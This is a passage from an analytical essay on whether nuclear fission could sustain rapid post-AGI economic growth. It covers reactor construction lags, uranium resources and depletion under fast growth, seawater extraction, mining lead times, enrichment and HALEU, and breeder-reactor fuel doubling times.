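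| Grid | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with 4-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.5 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.1 years |

Today's mostly fossil-fuelled economy reaches 0.79, or 0.58 if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much equipment. A nuclear-powered economy would therefore double more slowly than a fossil-fuelled one but slightly faster than one running on solar with batteries, at least until batteries get cheaper. It would double faster at Chinese reactor prices.

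These grid results leave out construction delays. When Binder adds delays, he assigns them by type of good, not by industry, so a reactor building takes no longer to finish than a warehouse. He wrote the appendices, which contain the details of the grid comparison, with heavy help from AI and calls them less polished than the main text.

A rough correction is possible. One divided by the growth rate measures how much capital the economy ties up, in years of its own net output. That comes to 1.27 years for the fossil economy and 2.0 for the nuclear one. Suppose the extra 0.73 is all reactors, and that only the reactors suffer a delay of *L* years. The growth rate then satisfies:

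*g* × (1.27 + 0.73 × e^(*gL*)) = 1

With a three-year lag, the nuclear economy doubles every 2.2 years instead of every 1.4. With a one-year lag, it doubles every 1.65 years. The same calculation for solar panels and batteries, with a three-month lag, gives 1.6 years. The doubling times for nuclear and solar are equal when the reactor lag is about ten months, which means building a reactor in a little under two years. That is slightly faster than the 27 months that fast robots might need with present designs, as estimated in the last section. The calculation is crude because the 1.27 already includes some power plants, but it suggests that reactors could nearly keep up with solar in an economy that used today's technology.

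### Binder's case against fission

Today's technology would soon be replaced in a takeoff, so the fourth part of Binder's series looks for the fastest energy system that known physics allows. He estimates that stripped-down solar, fossil and nuclear plants could all, within days or weeks, generate as much energy as it took to build them. He sets aside fission and fusion mainly because of their construction times, and fossil fuels because of their limited supply and effect on the climate, so he develops a detailed design only for solar.

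The design is a plastic film, about as heavy as a sheet of printer paper of the same size, that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. It would last one year. With iron-based batteries and a thousand kilometres of power line included, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Binder finds that it could double every 16 days once factories and delays are counted.

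We can test the objection to fission with the lag formula. If a reactor repaid its energy in one week and took no time to build, the fleet could double every five days. A three-year lag would stretch that to almost seven months. Even if robots built the reactor in six months, giving a lag of three months, the fleet would need about 33 days to double, twice as long as the solar film would need. Binder is therefore right about the long run, because as payback times shrink, doubling time depends almost entirely on the lag, and large reactors have the longest lag.

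Lightly built reactors are also harder to imagine than lightly built solar panels. Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. If everything doubles each year, a unit of electricity next year is worth half a unit today, and a plant delivers 97 percent of its lifetime value in its first five years. Builders could make a solar film that falls apart after one year, but a reactor has to contain its radioactive material while it runs and for years afterwards, so it would still need much of its steel and concrete.

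The solar design also has weak points. It relies on perovskite, a thin light-absorbing material that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder developed the design with help from an AI model, and nobody has built it.

### Small reactors

Binder's objection applies to large facilities, so small factory-built reactors might avoid it. But smaller reactors need more material per kilowatt. Halving a vessel's dimensions cuts its volume to an eighth but its surface only to a quarter, and some items, such as a control room, hardly shrink. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on small reactors, the lecturer concludes that being small "actually hurts" costs. He warns that the usual cost formula breaks down for very small reactors, but expects the general trend to hold.

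A common engineering rule of thumb is that a plant's cost grows with its output to the power of 0.6. If material use follows the same rule, a 300-megawatt reactor would need about 1.6 times as much material per kilowatt as a 1,000-megawatt one, and a payback time of six months would lengthen to nearly ten. But if human or robotic workers could finish the small reactor within a year, the lag would be six months and the fleet could double every 0.85 years, compared with 1.45 years for large reactors that take five years to build. Small reactors would keep this advantage as long as their lag stayed below two years, which allows roughly four years of construction, but China's Linglong One has already taken longer than that.

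Building a reactor factory also takes energy and equipment. In a steady economy, these are spread over decades of production. In an economy that doubles every year, the average piece of equipment is less than a year and a half old, so each reactor accounts for a much larger share of what went into the factory. For the solar design, Binder finds that including the factories cuts the growth rate from 35 a year to 20. Nobody seems to have done the same calculation for a reactor factory, whose heavy presses and welding machines would probably weigh more than a line that rolls out plastic film.

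### Objections from readers

Vasco Grilo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood" (Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). That seems fair, since the tables don't show whether AI will be able to replace all workers or whether governments would allow it. Binder instead makes an argument about competition between countries. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other consumed half, the first would have twice the other's production after two years.

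A reader of the first post asked who would buy all these goods, since consumers do not want a new car every other day. Another reader replied that automated factories could keep expanding without consumers, as they would on an empty planet, and that arms races have no natural limit. This reply better supports the claim that growth could happen than the claim that owners would choose it.

Another complaint, more relevant to reactors, is that four hours of batteries are far too little for a reliable solar grid. Binder agreed, and added that batteries can be expensive. His figure of 0.45 for solar with batteries is therefore too high for a grid that has to work through the night and through cloudy weeks, while the nuclear figure needs little adjustment because reactors run day and night. With today's technology, this could restore the lead that nuclear power loses through construction delays.

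The longest exchange was about computer chips. One reader thought advanced chip production, with its complicated factories and long lead times, was plausibly the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". The reader was not convinced that spending could speed up so complex an industry, and suggested the limit might appear after the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder admitted he had not studied chips in detail and that his tables could miss a bottleneck within a broader industry.

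Binder's answer, to start building before the capacity is needed, works less well for reactors. An economy can afford to start four or five times as many chip factories as it needs today if chips are a small expense. In an all-nuclear economy, reactors would be one of the largest expenses, and starting them early enough to keep up with growth would mean having 31 under construction for each one running.

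Reactor construction could keep up more easily in the early years of a takeoff. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow at its maximum rate immediately, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time. For reactors to keep their share of the grid during that doubling, builders would need 1.4 reactors under construction for each one running if each reactor took five years to build, but only about 0.5 if each took 27 months. When the next doubling takes two years, those figures rise to 4.7 and 1.2.

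## Uranium supply, from ore to reactor fuel

Each new reactor needs a large first load of uranium before it can generate power, then a smaller load every year it runs. Whether the world could supply enough fuel for a growing fleet during a takeoff depends on how much uranium there is and how fast miners and fuel factories could deliver it.

### What geologists have found

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the IAEA survey the world's uranium every two years, mostly using governments' own figures, and publish the results in a report known as the Red Book. The latest edition, published in September, lists identified resources of more than 8.1 million tonnes at the start of 2025, 2.1 percent more than the previous edition, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026).

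"Identified" means geologists have measured a deposit well enough to start planning a mine. The total includes only uranium that miners could recover for less than $260 a kilogram, and it excludes what they would lose in mining and processing, typically about a quarter of the metal in the ground. The NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025) classes about 60 percent of identified uranium as "reasonably assured", which means the measurements are good enough for a company to decide whether to build a mine. The other 40 percent is "inferred" and needs more drilling first.

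The two agencies also estimate how much uranium remains undiscovered. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025) gives these estimates, along with figures for unconventional uranium.

| Category | What it covers | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably assured | Well-measured deposits | about 4.9 |
| Inferred | Deposits that need more drilling | about 3.2 |
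| Undiscovered | Uranium that geologists expect to find, near known deposits or in similar rock elsewhere | 7.9 |
| Unconventional | Very poor ores, and traces in ores that companies mine for something else | about 57 |
| Seawater | Uranium dissolved in the oceans | over 4,000 |

The lower rows are much less certain. Nobody has drilled the undiscovered deposits, and their estimate counts all the metal in the ground. Much of the unconventional uranium is in phosphate rock, which companies mine for fertiliser, so uranium output would depend on demand for fertiliser. The Finnish company Terrafame has a nearly complete uranium plant at its nickel and zinc mine, where a tonne of ore contains only 17 grams of uranium. It wants the plant mainly to remove an impurity from its nickel.

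How much uranium is worth mining depends on the price. Traders quote the price per pound of uranium oxide, and $1 a pound equals $2.60 per kilogram of uranium. According to the NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2022* (2023), miners could have made a profit on only a quarter of the identified resources at the early 2021 price of about $30 a pound, and on three quarters at $50. This summer the price was about $90 a pound, or $234 per kilogram of uranium, according to Xataka's *Tenemos uranio para rato en el planeta*. That is enough to make nearly all of the identified resources worth mining.

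Reactor owners can afford natural uranium even at $260 a kilogram. Each kilogram yields about 43,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in a light-water reactor, so at that price the uranium adds only 0.6 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour.

### How long it would last

Reactors need 64,500 tonnes of uranium a year, according to the Red Book (Campbell, 2026, *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand*). The World Nuclear Association's figure of 68,920 tonnes covers a slightly larger fleet. At the higher rate, identified resources would last about 118 years. They would last 12 years at ten times that rate and 14 months at a hundred times that rate.

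Steady growth uses up a stock faster than these divisions suggest. If a stock would last *R* years at today's rate, and use doubles every *D* years, then it lasts:

*D* × log₂(1 + 0.69 × *R* / *D*) years

Each row of the table applies this formula to a larger stock, adding one more category of uranium to the row above. The figures assume that miners could extract all of the uranium.

| Uranium counted | Years at today's use | Years at 10 times | Years at 100 times | Years if use doubles every 3 years | Years if use doubles every year |
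|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 118 | 12 | 1.2 | 14 | 6.4 |
| plus undiscovered | 232 | 23 | 2.3 | 17 | 7.3 |
| plus unconventional | 1,060 | 106 | 11 | 24 | 9.5 |
| plus seawater | 59,000 | 5,900 | 590 | 41 | 15.3 |

If consumption doubled every year, reactors would use up the identified uranium in less than six and a half years, when the fleet would be about 80 times its present size. Adding the uranium in seawater would make the stock 500 times larger but allow only nine more years of growth.

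These figures are too optimistic because they leave out the extra uranium needed for a new reactor's first core. A large reactor starts with about 80 tonnes of fuel in its core and replaces about 19 tonnes a year. The first core takes roughly 410 tonnes of natural uranium, compared with about 170 tonnes for each later year. In a fleet that doubles every year, most reactors are new, so about three quarters of the identified uranium would go into first cores. The uranium would last just over five years, by which time the fleet would be nearly 40 times its present size.

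Over 60 years, a one-gigawatt light-water reactor uses about 10,000 tonnes of natural uranium, so the identified resources could supply about 780 such reactors for life, less than twice today's fleet. Even without a rapid energy expansion, the agencies expect total demand to exceed known resources by the 2080s in their high-growth case and by the 2110s in their low-growth case, assuming capacity stops growing in 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *Invest now to secure long-term uranium future, Red Book says*. Breeder reactors would get many times more energy from the same uranium.

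### Whether a higher price brings more uranium

Optimists object that dividing known uranium by yearly use is misleading, because companies look for new deposits only when they expect to sell the ore. The geologists Kenneth Deffeyes and Ian MacGregor made the best-known version of this argument in *Scientific American* in 1980. They sorted the uranium in the Earth's crust by the richness of the rock that contains it and found that the amounts roughly follow a bell-shaped curve. Very rich ore is rare, and most uranium is in ordinary rock with a few grams per tonne. Miners extract ore from the rich side of the curve, where each tenfold drop in ore grade brings about 300 times as much uranium.

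If a kilogram costs twice as much to extract from ore half as rich, the curve implies that the amount of uranium available grows with the price to the power of about 2.5, so doubling the price would make 5.6 times as much uranium worth mining. Later studies added the effect of better mining methods and reached similar conclusions. MIT's *The Future of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) estimated that if the world had ten times as many light-water reactors, and each ran for 60 years, uranium would probably cost about 50 percent more.

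The Red Book's cost categories allow a rough test of the exponent. The table uses NEA and IAEA figures for the start of 2021. The last column gives the exponent that would account for the increase in uranium resources from one cost limit to the next.

| Cost limit per kilogram | Identified resources (tonnes) | Increase over the row above | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 776,000 | – | – |
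| $80 | 1,991,000 | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| $130 | 6,079,000 | 3.1 times | 2.3 |
| $260 | 7,918,000 | 1.3 times | 0.4 |

The exponent for the step from $80 to $130 nearly matches Deffeyes and MacGregor's, but the exponent for the step to $260 is far lower. Optimists can explain this by arguing that the price has rarely been that high, so companies have had little reason to drill for such expensive ore. The low exponent for the first step is unreliable because Australia and some other countries do not report their cheapest uranium separately.

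Recent history gives the optimists less support. The uranium price has roughly tripled since early 2021, yet identified resources have barely grown, from 8.07 million tonnes in 2019 to a little over 8.1 million. It may be too early to judge, because exploration responds slowly. Spending on exploration and mine development fell from over $2 billion in 2014 to $250 million in 2020, then recovered to a combined $1.8 billion in 2023 and 2024. The amount of uranium that costs less than $40 a kilogram to extract fell 28 percent between 2019 and 2021 and another 14 percent by 2023, although inflation and changes in how Canada reports its deposits explain part of the fall.

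Michael Dittmar's forecast that world uranium production would peak around 2015 and then decline has not come true. Production fell to about 47,000 tonnes in 2020, but largely because companies idled mines when prices were low. These mines could have produced another 29,400 tonnes a year. Companies have since restarted many of them, and the world mined 61,924 tonnes in 2024. Dittmar was right that individual mines run down. The IAEA forecasts that output from existing mines will at least halve by 2040, according to Times of Oman's *Global nuclear expansion faces uranium supply challenge as existing mines decline* (2026).

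The energy needed for extraction also limits how low a grade of ore is worth mining. A light-water reactor could generate about 130 kilowatt-hours from the uranium in a tonne of average rock, but crushing the rock and dissolving the uranium would use up much of that. Ore with 10 grams of uranium a tonne would yield more than 400 kilowatt-hours, which leaves a comfortable surplus. Below that grade, rock is a poor source of fuel for reactors that use half a percent of their uranium.

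If the exponent of 2.5 holds, each doubling of the uranium price would allow about two and a half more doublings of the fleet. At four times the top of the Red Book's price range, uranium would add only 2.4 cents to a kilowatt-hour. Price would therefore not stop a rapidly growing fleet for some time, but geologists would have to find ore, and miners open mines, much faster than they do now.

### Uranium from seawater

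The oceans contain more than 4 billion tonnes of uranium, and finding it requires no exploration. But seawater contains only three or four parts per billion, or about 3.3 milligrams per cubic metre. The uranium is bound to oxygen and carbonate, and any extraction method has to separate it from salts that are millions of times more abundant.

The leading method of extracting uranium from seawater uses amidoxime, a chemical group that binds uranium more strongly than carbonate does. Japanese researchers pioneered its use in the 1980s. Chemists attach amidoxime to polyethylene fibres. Workers would braid the fibres into long strands, anchor them in an ocean current for several weeks, haul them up and rinse off the uranium with acid. They could then reuse the strands.

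Trials have so far extracted only small amounts of uranium from seawater. Around the year 2000, a Japanese team collected about a kilogram of yellowcake, the uranium oxide powder that mines sell, from fabric hung in the open ocean. Japanese braids later took up about 1.5 grams of uranium per kilogram of fibre in a month, and American fibres took up roughly 3 to 6 grams per kilogram in two months. In 2018, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and LCW Supercritical Technologies made five grams of yellowcake with amidoxime fibres.

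Research has since moved mostly to China. The NEA and IAEA describe porous films that adsorb up to 20 times as much uranium as earlier ones, tiny calcium carbonate spheres that dissolve in acid to release their uranium, and ground crab shell. Other researchers set a record for uranium uptake over 90 days in natural seawater, using a porous material with conducting chains that draw ions in electrically. A Stanford University group extracted uranium with an electric current. Its material held nine times as much as the best ordinary adsorbent and filled four times as fast. All of these are laboratory results. In the sea, algae and shellfish grow on the fibres, other metals compete for the binding sites, and each acid rinse damages the material.

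The hardest part of extracting uranium from seawater is the amount of water. One gigawatt of light-water capacity needs about 170 tonnes of uranium a year, the amount in 52 cubic kilometres of seawater. If the collecting fibres caught all the uranium, about 1,600 cubic metres of water would have to flow past them every second, which is 70 percent of the flow of the Rhine. If they caught a tenth, the flow would have to match the Mississippi's. A reactor's own cooling water contains only about 3 percent of the uranium the reactor needs.

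Pumping seawater through uranium-collecting fibres would use too much energy. The uranium in a cubic metre of seawater would provide enough electricity to lift that water about 50 metres, so if the fibres caught a tenth of the uranium, lifting the water five metres would use all the electricity gained. Designers therefore rely on natural currents, which might be strong enough for a moderate expansion. But nuclear power would need 4 TWe of reactors to keep its present share of an energy system ten times larger. Supplying them from seawater would take twice the flow of the Gulf Stream off Florida if the fibres caught a tenth of the uranium.

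Producing enough fibre looks manageable. If each kilogram collects 3 to 6 grams of uranium in two months, a large reactor needs 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes of fibre in the water at any time. If the fibre lasted a year, 4,000 reactors would need about 20 to 40 million tonnes of new fibre a year, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's present plastic production.

Estimates of the cost of extracting uranium from seawater mostly range from about $400 to $1,200 a kilogram, based on small tests. Laboratory progress cut the estimates by a factor of three to four in the years up to 2016. At $1,000 a kilogram, uranium would add about 2.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, which would be unwelcome today but affordable for an economy that badly needed power. The estimates depend heavily on how many times each fibre can be reused, which nobody has tested at scale.

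Depletion of the oceans' uranium would not be a problem for a long time. Even without breeders, the 15,000 reactors in Derek Abbott's scenario would use only about 2 percent of it in 30 years, the period within which he expected the falling concentration to make extraction impractical. The water near the fibres would run low on uranium much sooner, so operators would have to spread the fibres over many currents.

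If the fibres last, uranium supply from seawater would be easier to double quickly in a takeoff than supply from thousands of separate mines. Factories could make the fibres in long production runs, and nobody would have to explore for ore or prove that a deposit was worth mining.

### How fast mines could open

Mines now produce nearly as much uranium as reactors use. The market-research summary *Uranium Mining Industry Report 2026* (2026) estimates output of 63,900 tonnes in 2025 and forecasts 70,400 tonnes for 2026. Utilities' stocks, recycled fuel and other secondary sources have recently added about 10,500 tonnes a year.

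It usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from finding a uranium deposit to mining it, according to the IAEA. Xataka, citing the new Red Book, gives 15 to 20 years to develop a project. The Canadian company NexGen found the Arrow deposit in Saskatchewan in 2014 and received approval to build its Rook I mine there only this year. Rook I could produce up to 30 million pounds of uranium oxide annually in its early years, according to Navoiyuran (2026), Uzbekistan's state uranium company. That is about 11,500 tonnes of uranium, or a sixth of what the world's reactors need each year.

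Construction takes only a small part of this time. Navoiyuran's digest lists March 2026 as the start of site works at Wheeler River, another Canadian project, with first output by mid-2028. Most of the rest goes to drilling, environmental studies, financing and permits. Robots could drill many more holes at once, and AI could interpret the results and draft the permit applications, but governments would still have to approve the mines. Western Australia bans new uranium mines, and a 2021 law in Greenland halted a large project there.

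Kazakhstan's record is the best guide to how quickly uranium output can grow. Its output rose from about 5,300 tonnes in 2006 to about 17,800 in 2010, doubling roughly every two and a quarter years. Its companies use in-situ leaching, which produces more than half of the world's uranium. They drill wells into sandstone, pump in a weak acid that dissolves the uranium, and pump the liquid back out. But this method works only where water can flow through the rock, and the companies were working deposits that Soviet geologists had already mapped.

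Even if every known deposit opened at once, miners could extract only a tenth of each per year under Dittmar's rule. The full 8.1 million tonnes would then yield 810,000 tonnes a year, about 12 times what reactors use today. That would run 4,800 large reactors for ten years, with nothing left for first cores.

Output from some of the largest deposits could not respond to demand for uranium. Olympic Dam in Australia holds 17 percent of the world's identified uranium resources, but its owner, BHP, mines the uranium as a co-product of copper. An industrial explosion would also need huge amounts of copper, so output at Olympic Dam might rise anyway.

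A fleet that doubled every year would need about 230,000 tonnes of uranium in its first year, more than three times what mines now produce. About 160,000 tonnes would go into first cores and the rest into refuelling today's reactors. Miners would have some warning, since a reactor that robots took 27 months to build would not need fuel until the end of construction. But the uranium would have to leave the mine well before then, because the journey to the reactor can take up to 18 months, according to *Uranium market*, a page by Yellow Cake, a British company that buys and stores uranium. With an 18-month lead, miners supplying a fleet that doubled every year would have to produce enough for a fleet nearly three times as large as the one then running.

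### Conversion and enrichment

Uranium passes through three kinds of factory between the mine and the reactor. Conversion plants turn yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. Enrichment plants raise its share of uranium-235. Fabrication plants turn the enriched uranium into fuel.

Conversion is the most constrained step in the fuel supply today. The IAEA describes capacity as already insufficient and expects it to fall further behind demand through 2040. Demand dropped after the Fukushima accident, and the only American conversion plant stood idle from 2017 to 2023. The plants use ordinary but hazardous chemistry, so a determined builder could probably add capacity faster than new mines could open.

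Enrichment plants spin the gas in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall, and operators repeat the separation through many machines in a row. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number of SWU depends on how much the plant concentrates the uranium-235 and how much of it the plant leaves in the waste stream, or tails.

To make *P* kilograms of product with a uranium-235 share of *p*, from natural uranium with a share of *f* and with tails of share *w*, the plant needs this much natural uranium:

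*F* = *P* × (*p* − *w*) / (*f* − *w*)

The leftover tails weigh *W* = *F* − *P*. The separative work is:

SWU = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

A large reactor uses about 19 tonnes of fuel a year, enriched to 4.4 percent uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent. If the tails contain 0.25 percent, each kilogram of fuel requires 9.0 kilograms of natural uranium and 6.7 separative work units (SWU), so a year's fuel requires 171 tonnes of natural uranium and about 127,000 SWU. A centrifuge uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so enrichment uses less than a thousandth of the electricity the reactor generates. A first core needs about 240,000 SWU, nearly twice as much as a year's refuelling.

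Enrichment plant operators can use less uranium by doing more separative work, or the reverse. The table shows the options for producing the same 19 tonnes of fuel.

| Uranium-235 left in the tails | Natural uranium needed (tonnes) | Enrichment needed (SWU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 percent | 213 | 105,000 |
| 0.25 percent | 171 | 127,000 |
| 0.15 percent | 144 | 162,000 |

Lowering the uranium-235 left in the tails from 0.25 to 0.15 percent saves 16 percent of the uranium but takes 28 percent more enrichment. At this summer's uranium price, this saves money if a SWU costs less than about $180. Even if the tails contained no uranium-235, the reactor would need about 118 tonnes of natural uranium. In a rapid expansion with scarce uranium and plenty of centrifuges, lowering the tails to 0.15 percent would stretch the ore by perhaps a fifth.

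Enriching old tails again could help for a while. The world had about 1.2 million tonnes of tails in 2021. If they contain 0.3 percent uranium-235 on average, they would yield the equivalent of about 320,000 tonnes of natural uranium, less than five years of present use.

World enrichment capacity is about 60 million SWU a year, more than the roughly 50 million that reactors need. According to Yellow Cake, Russia has about 45 percent of this capacity and 20 percent of conversion capacity. Enrichment plants outside Russia could supply only about two thirds of the world's reactors. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until 2028, because American utilities could not replace the Russian supply immediately.

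A fleet of 4 TWe would need about 500 million separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, eight times today's capacity. Centrifuges are small, identical machines that factories make in large numbers, so robots could probably expand enrichment capacity faster than reactor capacity. Politics may be a bigger constraint than manufacturing, because the same machines can enrich uranium for weapons and governments would be reluctant to let them spread to many countries.

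### Fuel factories and the HALEU shortage

Fabrication plants turn enriched uranium into a ceramic, press it into pellets the size of a fingertip, and seal the pellets in zirconium tubes. They bundle the tubes into assemblies that fit one type of reactor. Existing factories can make considerably more light-water fuel than reactors now use. A fast-growing fleet would soon use up this spare capacity, because a reactor's first core needs as much fuel as four years of refuelling. A fleet that doubled every year would need more than three times as much new fuel per running reactor as today's fleet.

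Changing fuel suppliers is slow even when capacity exists. A utility normally tests a few assemblies from a new supplier for several years before it loads a full batch, since a leaking fuel tube would contaminate the cooling water. Regulators could shorten those tests for a fleet of identical reactors, but learning how fuel behaves after four years in a core takes about four years unless it is tested in a reactor with a stronger flow of neutrons.

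Many new designs, including several small modular reactors, need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which almost nobody sells. HALEU contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235, which allows smaller cores and longer runs between refuellings. Ordinary reactors use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, and the industry has built its plants, containers and licences around that limit. The NEA and IAEA described Russia as the only country with an established commercial HALEU supply chain.

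Production of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent is held back by a lack of licensed equipment for the last enrichment step and of customers to pay for it, not by physics. One kilogram takes about 42 kilograms of natural uranium and 41 SWU, and more than four fifths of that work goes into the first step, from natural uranium to 5 percent, which ordinary plants already do. Enrichers will not build equipment for the last step without fuel orders, but reactor developers find it hard to win reactor orders without a fuel supply.

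The US Department of Energy has tried to break this deadlock by buying HALEU and diluting some of its weapons-grade stock. Centrus, an American enrichment company, had delivered about 900 kilograms to the department by mid-2025. The department has estimated that developers will need more than 40 tonnes by 2030. In a takeoff, light-water reactors that use ordinary fuel would therefore have a head start of several years over most of the newer designs, although bulk government orders for HALEU could narrow the gap.

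### Evidence to watch for

A plant that extracted about 170 tonnes of uranium a year from seawater, enough for one large reactor, would do the most to settle how much uranium is available. It would have to run for several years, reuse the fibres that absorb the uranium many times, and sell the uranium for well under $1,000 a kilogram. Even ten tonnes a year from the open sea would be more informative than any new laboratory record, because it would show whether the fibres survive algae, storms and repeated rinsing.

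The next two or three Red Books will test Deffeyes and MacGregor's curve, because uranium prices are now about three times their early 2021 level and exploration spending has recovered. If identified resources climb well past 10 million tonnes over the next decade, the optimists will have good evidence that higher prices lead companies to find more uranium. If resources remain near 8 million tonnes despite several billion dollars of new drilling, Dittmar's pessimism about how much uranium is in the ground will look better founded than his production forecast.

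The speed of mining is easier to observe. If several new mines in different countries went from discovery to first output within five years, that would show that companies can shorten the lead time. A fast start at Rook I would show only that they can build quickly once they have permits. For HALEU, the first sign would be a plant outside Russia producing several tonnes a year under ordinary commercial contracts.

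## Breeder reactors and how fast they can multiply their fuel

A breeder reactor could in principle split nearly all of its uranium, so it would need about one tonne a year per gigawatt of capacity, compared with 170 for a light-water reactor. The 1.2 million tonnes of leftover uranium already in storage would fuel 4,000 large breeders for 300 years. The difficulty in a rapid expansion would be starting them, because each breeder needs several tonnes of plutonium or highly enriched fuel before it can run, and then takes years to make enough for a second reactor.

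### From uranium-238 to plutonium

When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within hours into neptunium-239. That decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of a little over two days. This happens in every uranium-fuelled reactor, but a light-water reactor makes only about six new fissile atoms for every ten it destroys. The breeding ratio is the number of fissile atoms made divided by the number destroyed, and a breeder has a ratio above one.

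Whether a reactor can breed depends on how many neutrons it has to spare. Fissile atoms have to absorb one neutron from each generation to keep the chain reaction going. Steel, coolant and fission fragments absorb others, and some escape. Only the remainder can turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Till and Chang (2011), in *Plentiful Energy*, work out this balance for several designs. Both men led fast-reactor research at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Their figures are for each neutron that a fissile atom absorbs:

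| | Light-water reactor | Fast reactor, oxide fuel | Fast reactor, metal fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released by fissile atoms | 1.92 | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| Extra neutrons from splitting fertile atoms | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Needed to continue the chain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost in other ways | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Left over to make new fissile atoms (the breeding ratio) | 0.59 | 1.33 | 1.63 |

Reactors breed fuel better with fast neutrons for two reasons. Plutonium-239 sometimes absorbs a slow neutron without splitting, which wastes both the neutron and the atom, but it usually splits when it absorbs a fast one. Fast neutrons can also split some of the uranium-238 directly.

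Designers therefore have to keep the neutrons fast, which rules out water as a coolant because its hydrogen atoms slow them down. Nearly all breeders have used liquid sodium instead. Nuclei are less likely to absorb fast neutrons, so the core has to contain more than 20 percent fissile material, compared with 3 to 5 percent in a light-water reactor. A blanket of uranium-238 around the core absorbs neutrons that leak out, which turns some of it into plutonium. Metal fuel gives a higher breeding ratio than oxide because it packs more heavy atoms into the same space and contains no oxygen to slow the neutrons.

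Breeding saves uranium only if the fuel is recycled. Radiation wears out the steel tubes around the fuel after three or four years, when only about 15 percent of the heavy atoms have split. Each time, a reprocessing plant has to remove the fission fragments and make the rest into new fuel. Till and Chang estimate that without recycling, a large fast reactor would use about 0.7 percent of the mined uranium, compared with 0.6 percent for a light-water reactor, because most of the uranium would stay at the enrichment plant.

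### How long one breeder takes to fuel another

The fissile doubling time is the time a breeder needs to make enough surplus fuel to start a second reactor like itself:

fissile doubling time = fissile inventory / ((breeding ratio − 1) × fissile material consumed per year)

The inventory includes the fuel in the core and all the fuel that is cooling, being reprocessed or on its way back to the reactor. Suppose a one-gigawatt breeder has an inventory of 5 tonnes and consumes 1 tonne a year. At a breeding ratio of 1.2, the yearly surplus is 0.2 tonnes and the doubling time is 25 years. At a ratio of 1.5, the doubling time is 10 years.

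A one-gigawatt fast reactor that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity splits about 0.96 tonnes of heavy atoms in a year at full power, or 0.8 tonnes if it runs 85 percent of the time, so one tonne a year is a slight overestimate.

An inventory of five tonnes per gigawatt is slightly too low. Superphénix, a French breeder of 1.2 GWe, held 5.8 tonnes of plutonium in its core, including 4.1 tonnes of plutonium-239, and its designers planned to replace a third of the core each year. With two years' worth of replacement fuel outside the reactor, the inventory would have been 5.6 tonnes of plutonium-239 per gigawatt, or 8 tonnes of plutonium of all kinds. Till and Chang's metal-fuelled design has about the same total inventory. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a start-up load of 7 to 10 tonnes of plutonium and similar heavy elements.

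The breeding ratio is the least well supported of the three inputs. Till and Chang's 1.33 for oxide and 1.63 for metal are calculations for designs that favour breeding. According to Nave, in *Fast Breeder Reactors*, designers of sodium-cooled breeders aimed for 1.4 and achieved about 1.2. Michael Dittmar, who also doubted that uranium mines could keep up with demand, is sceptical of the claimed ratios and points out in *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) that the IAEA's database of fast reactors lists design values but no measured ones. French engineers did report a ratio of about 1.16 for their Phénix reactor after reprocessing its fuel, which means it made more fuel than it used, but this is far below the 1.63 calculated for metal.

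A fleet of breeders can double faster than a single breeder can fuel a second one, because operators can pool the surplus fuel and start new reactors without waiting for each old one to produce a full load. If every gigawatt yields a surplus *s* each year and needs an inventory *I*, the fleet grows at a continuous rate of *s*/*I* and doubles in 0.69 times the time a single breeder takes to fuel a second one. A derivation by the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory treats fleet growth in the same way.

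| Design | Inventory (tonnes per GWe) | Surplus (tonnes a year) | Years for one reactor to fuel another | Years for a fleet to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, ratio 1.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 25 | 17 |
| Illustration, ratio 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Metal fuel, ratio 1.63 (Till and Chang) | 8.3 | 0.63 | 13 | 9 |
| Metal fuel (Blees) | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 14 |
| Oxide fuel, ratio 1.23, five years of cooling | 16 | 0.2 | about 75 | about 50 |

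The simple formula reproduces Till and Chang's own range of 7.5 to 10 years for a metal-fuelled fleet. The European Nuclear Society's *doubling time* gives 8 to 20 years for breeders in general. The fourth row uses figures from slides by Blees (2016), an advocate of the same metal-fuelled reactor, and gives a noticeably longer time than Till and Chang's.

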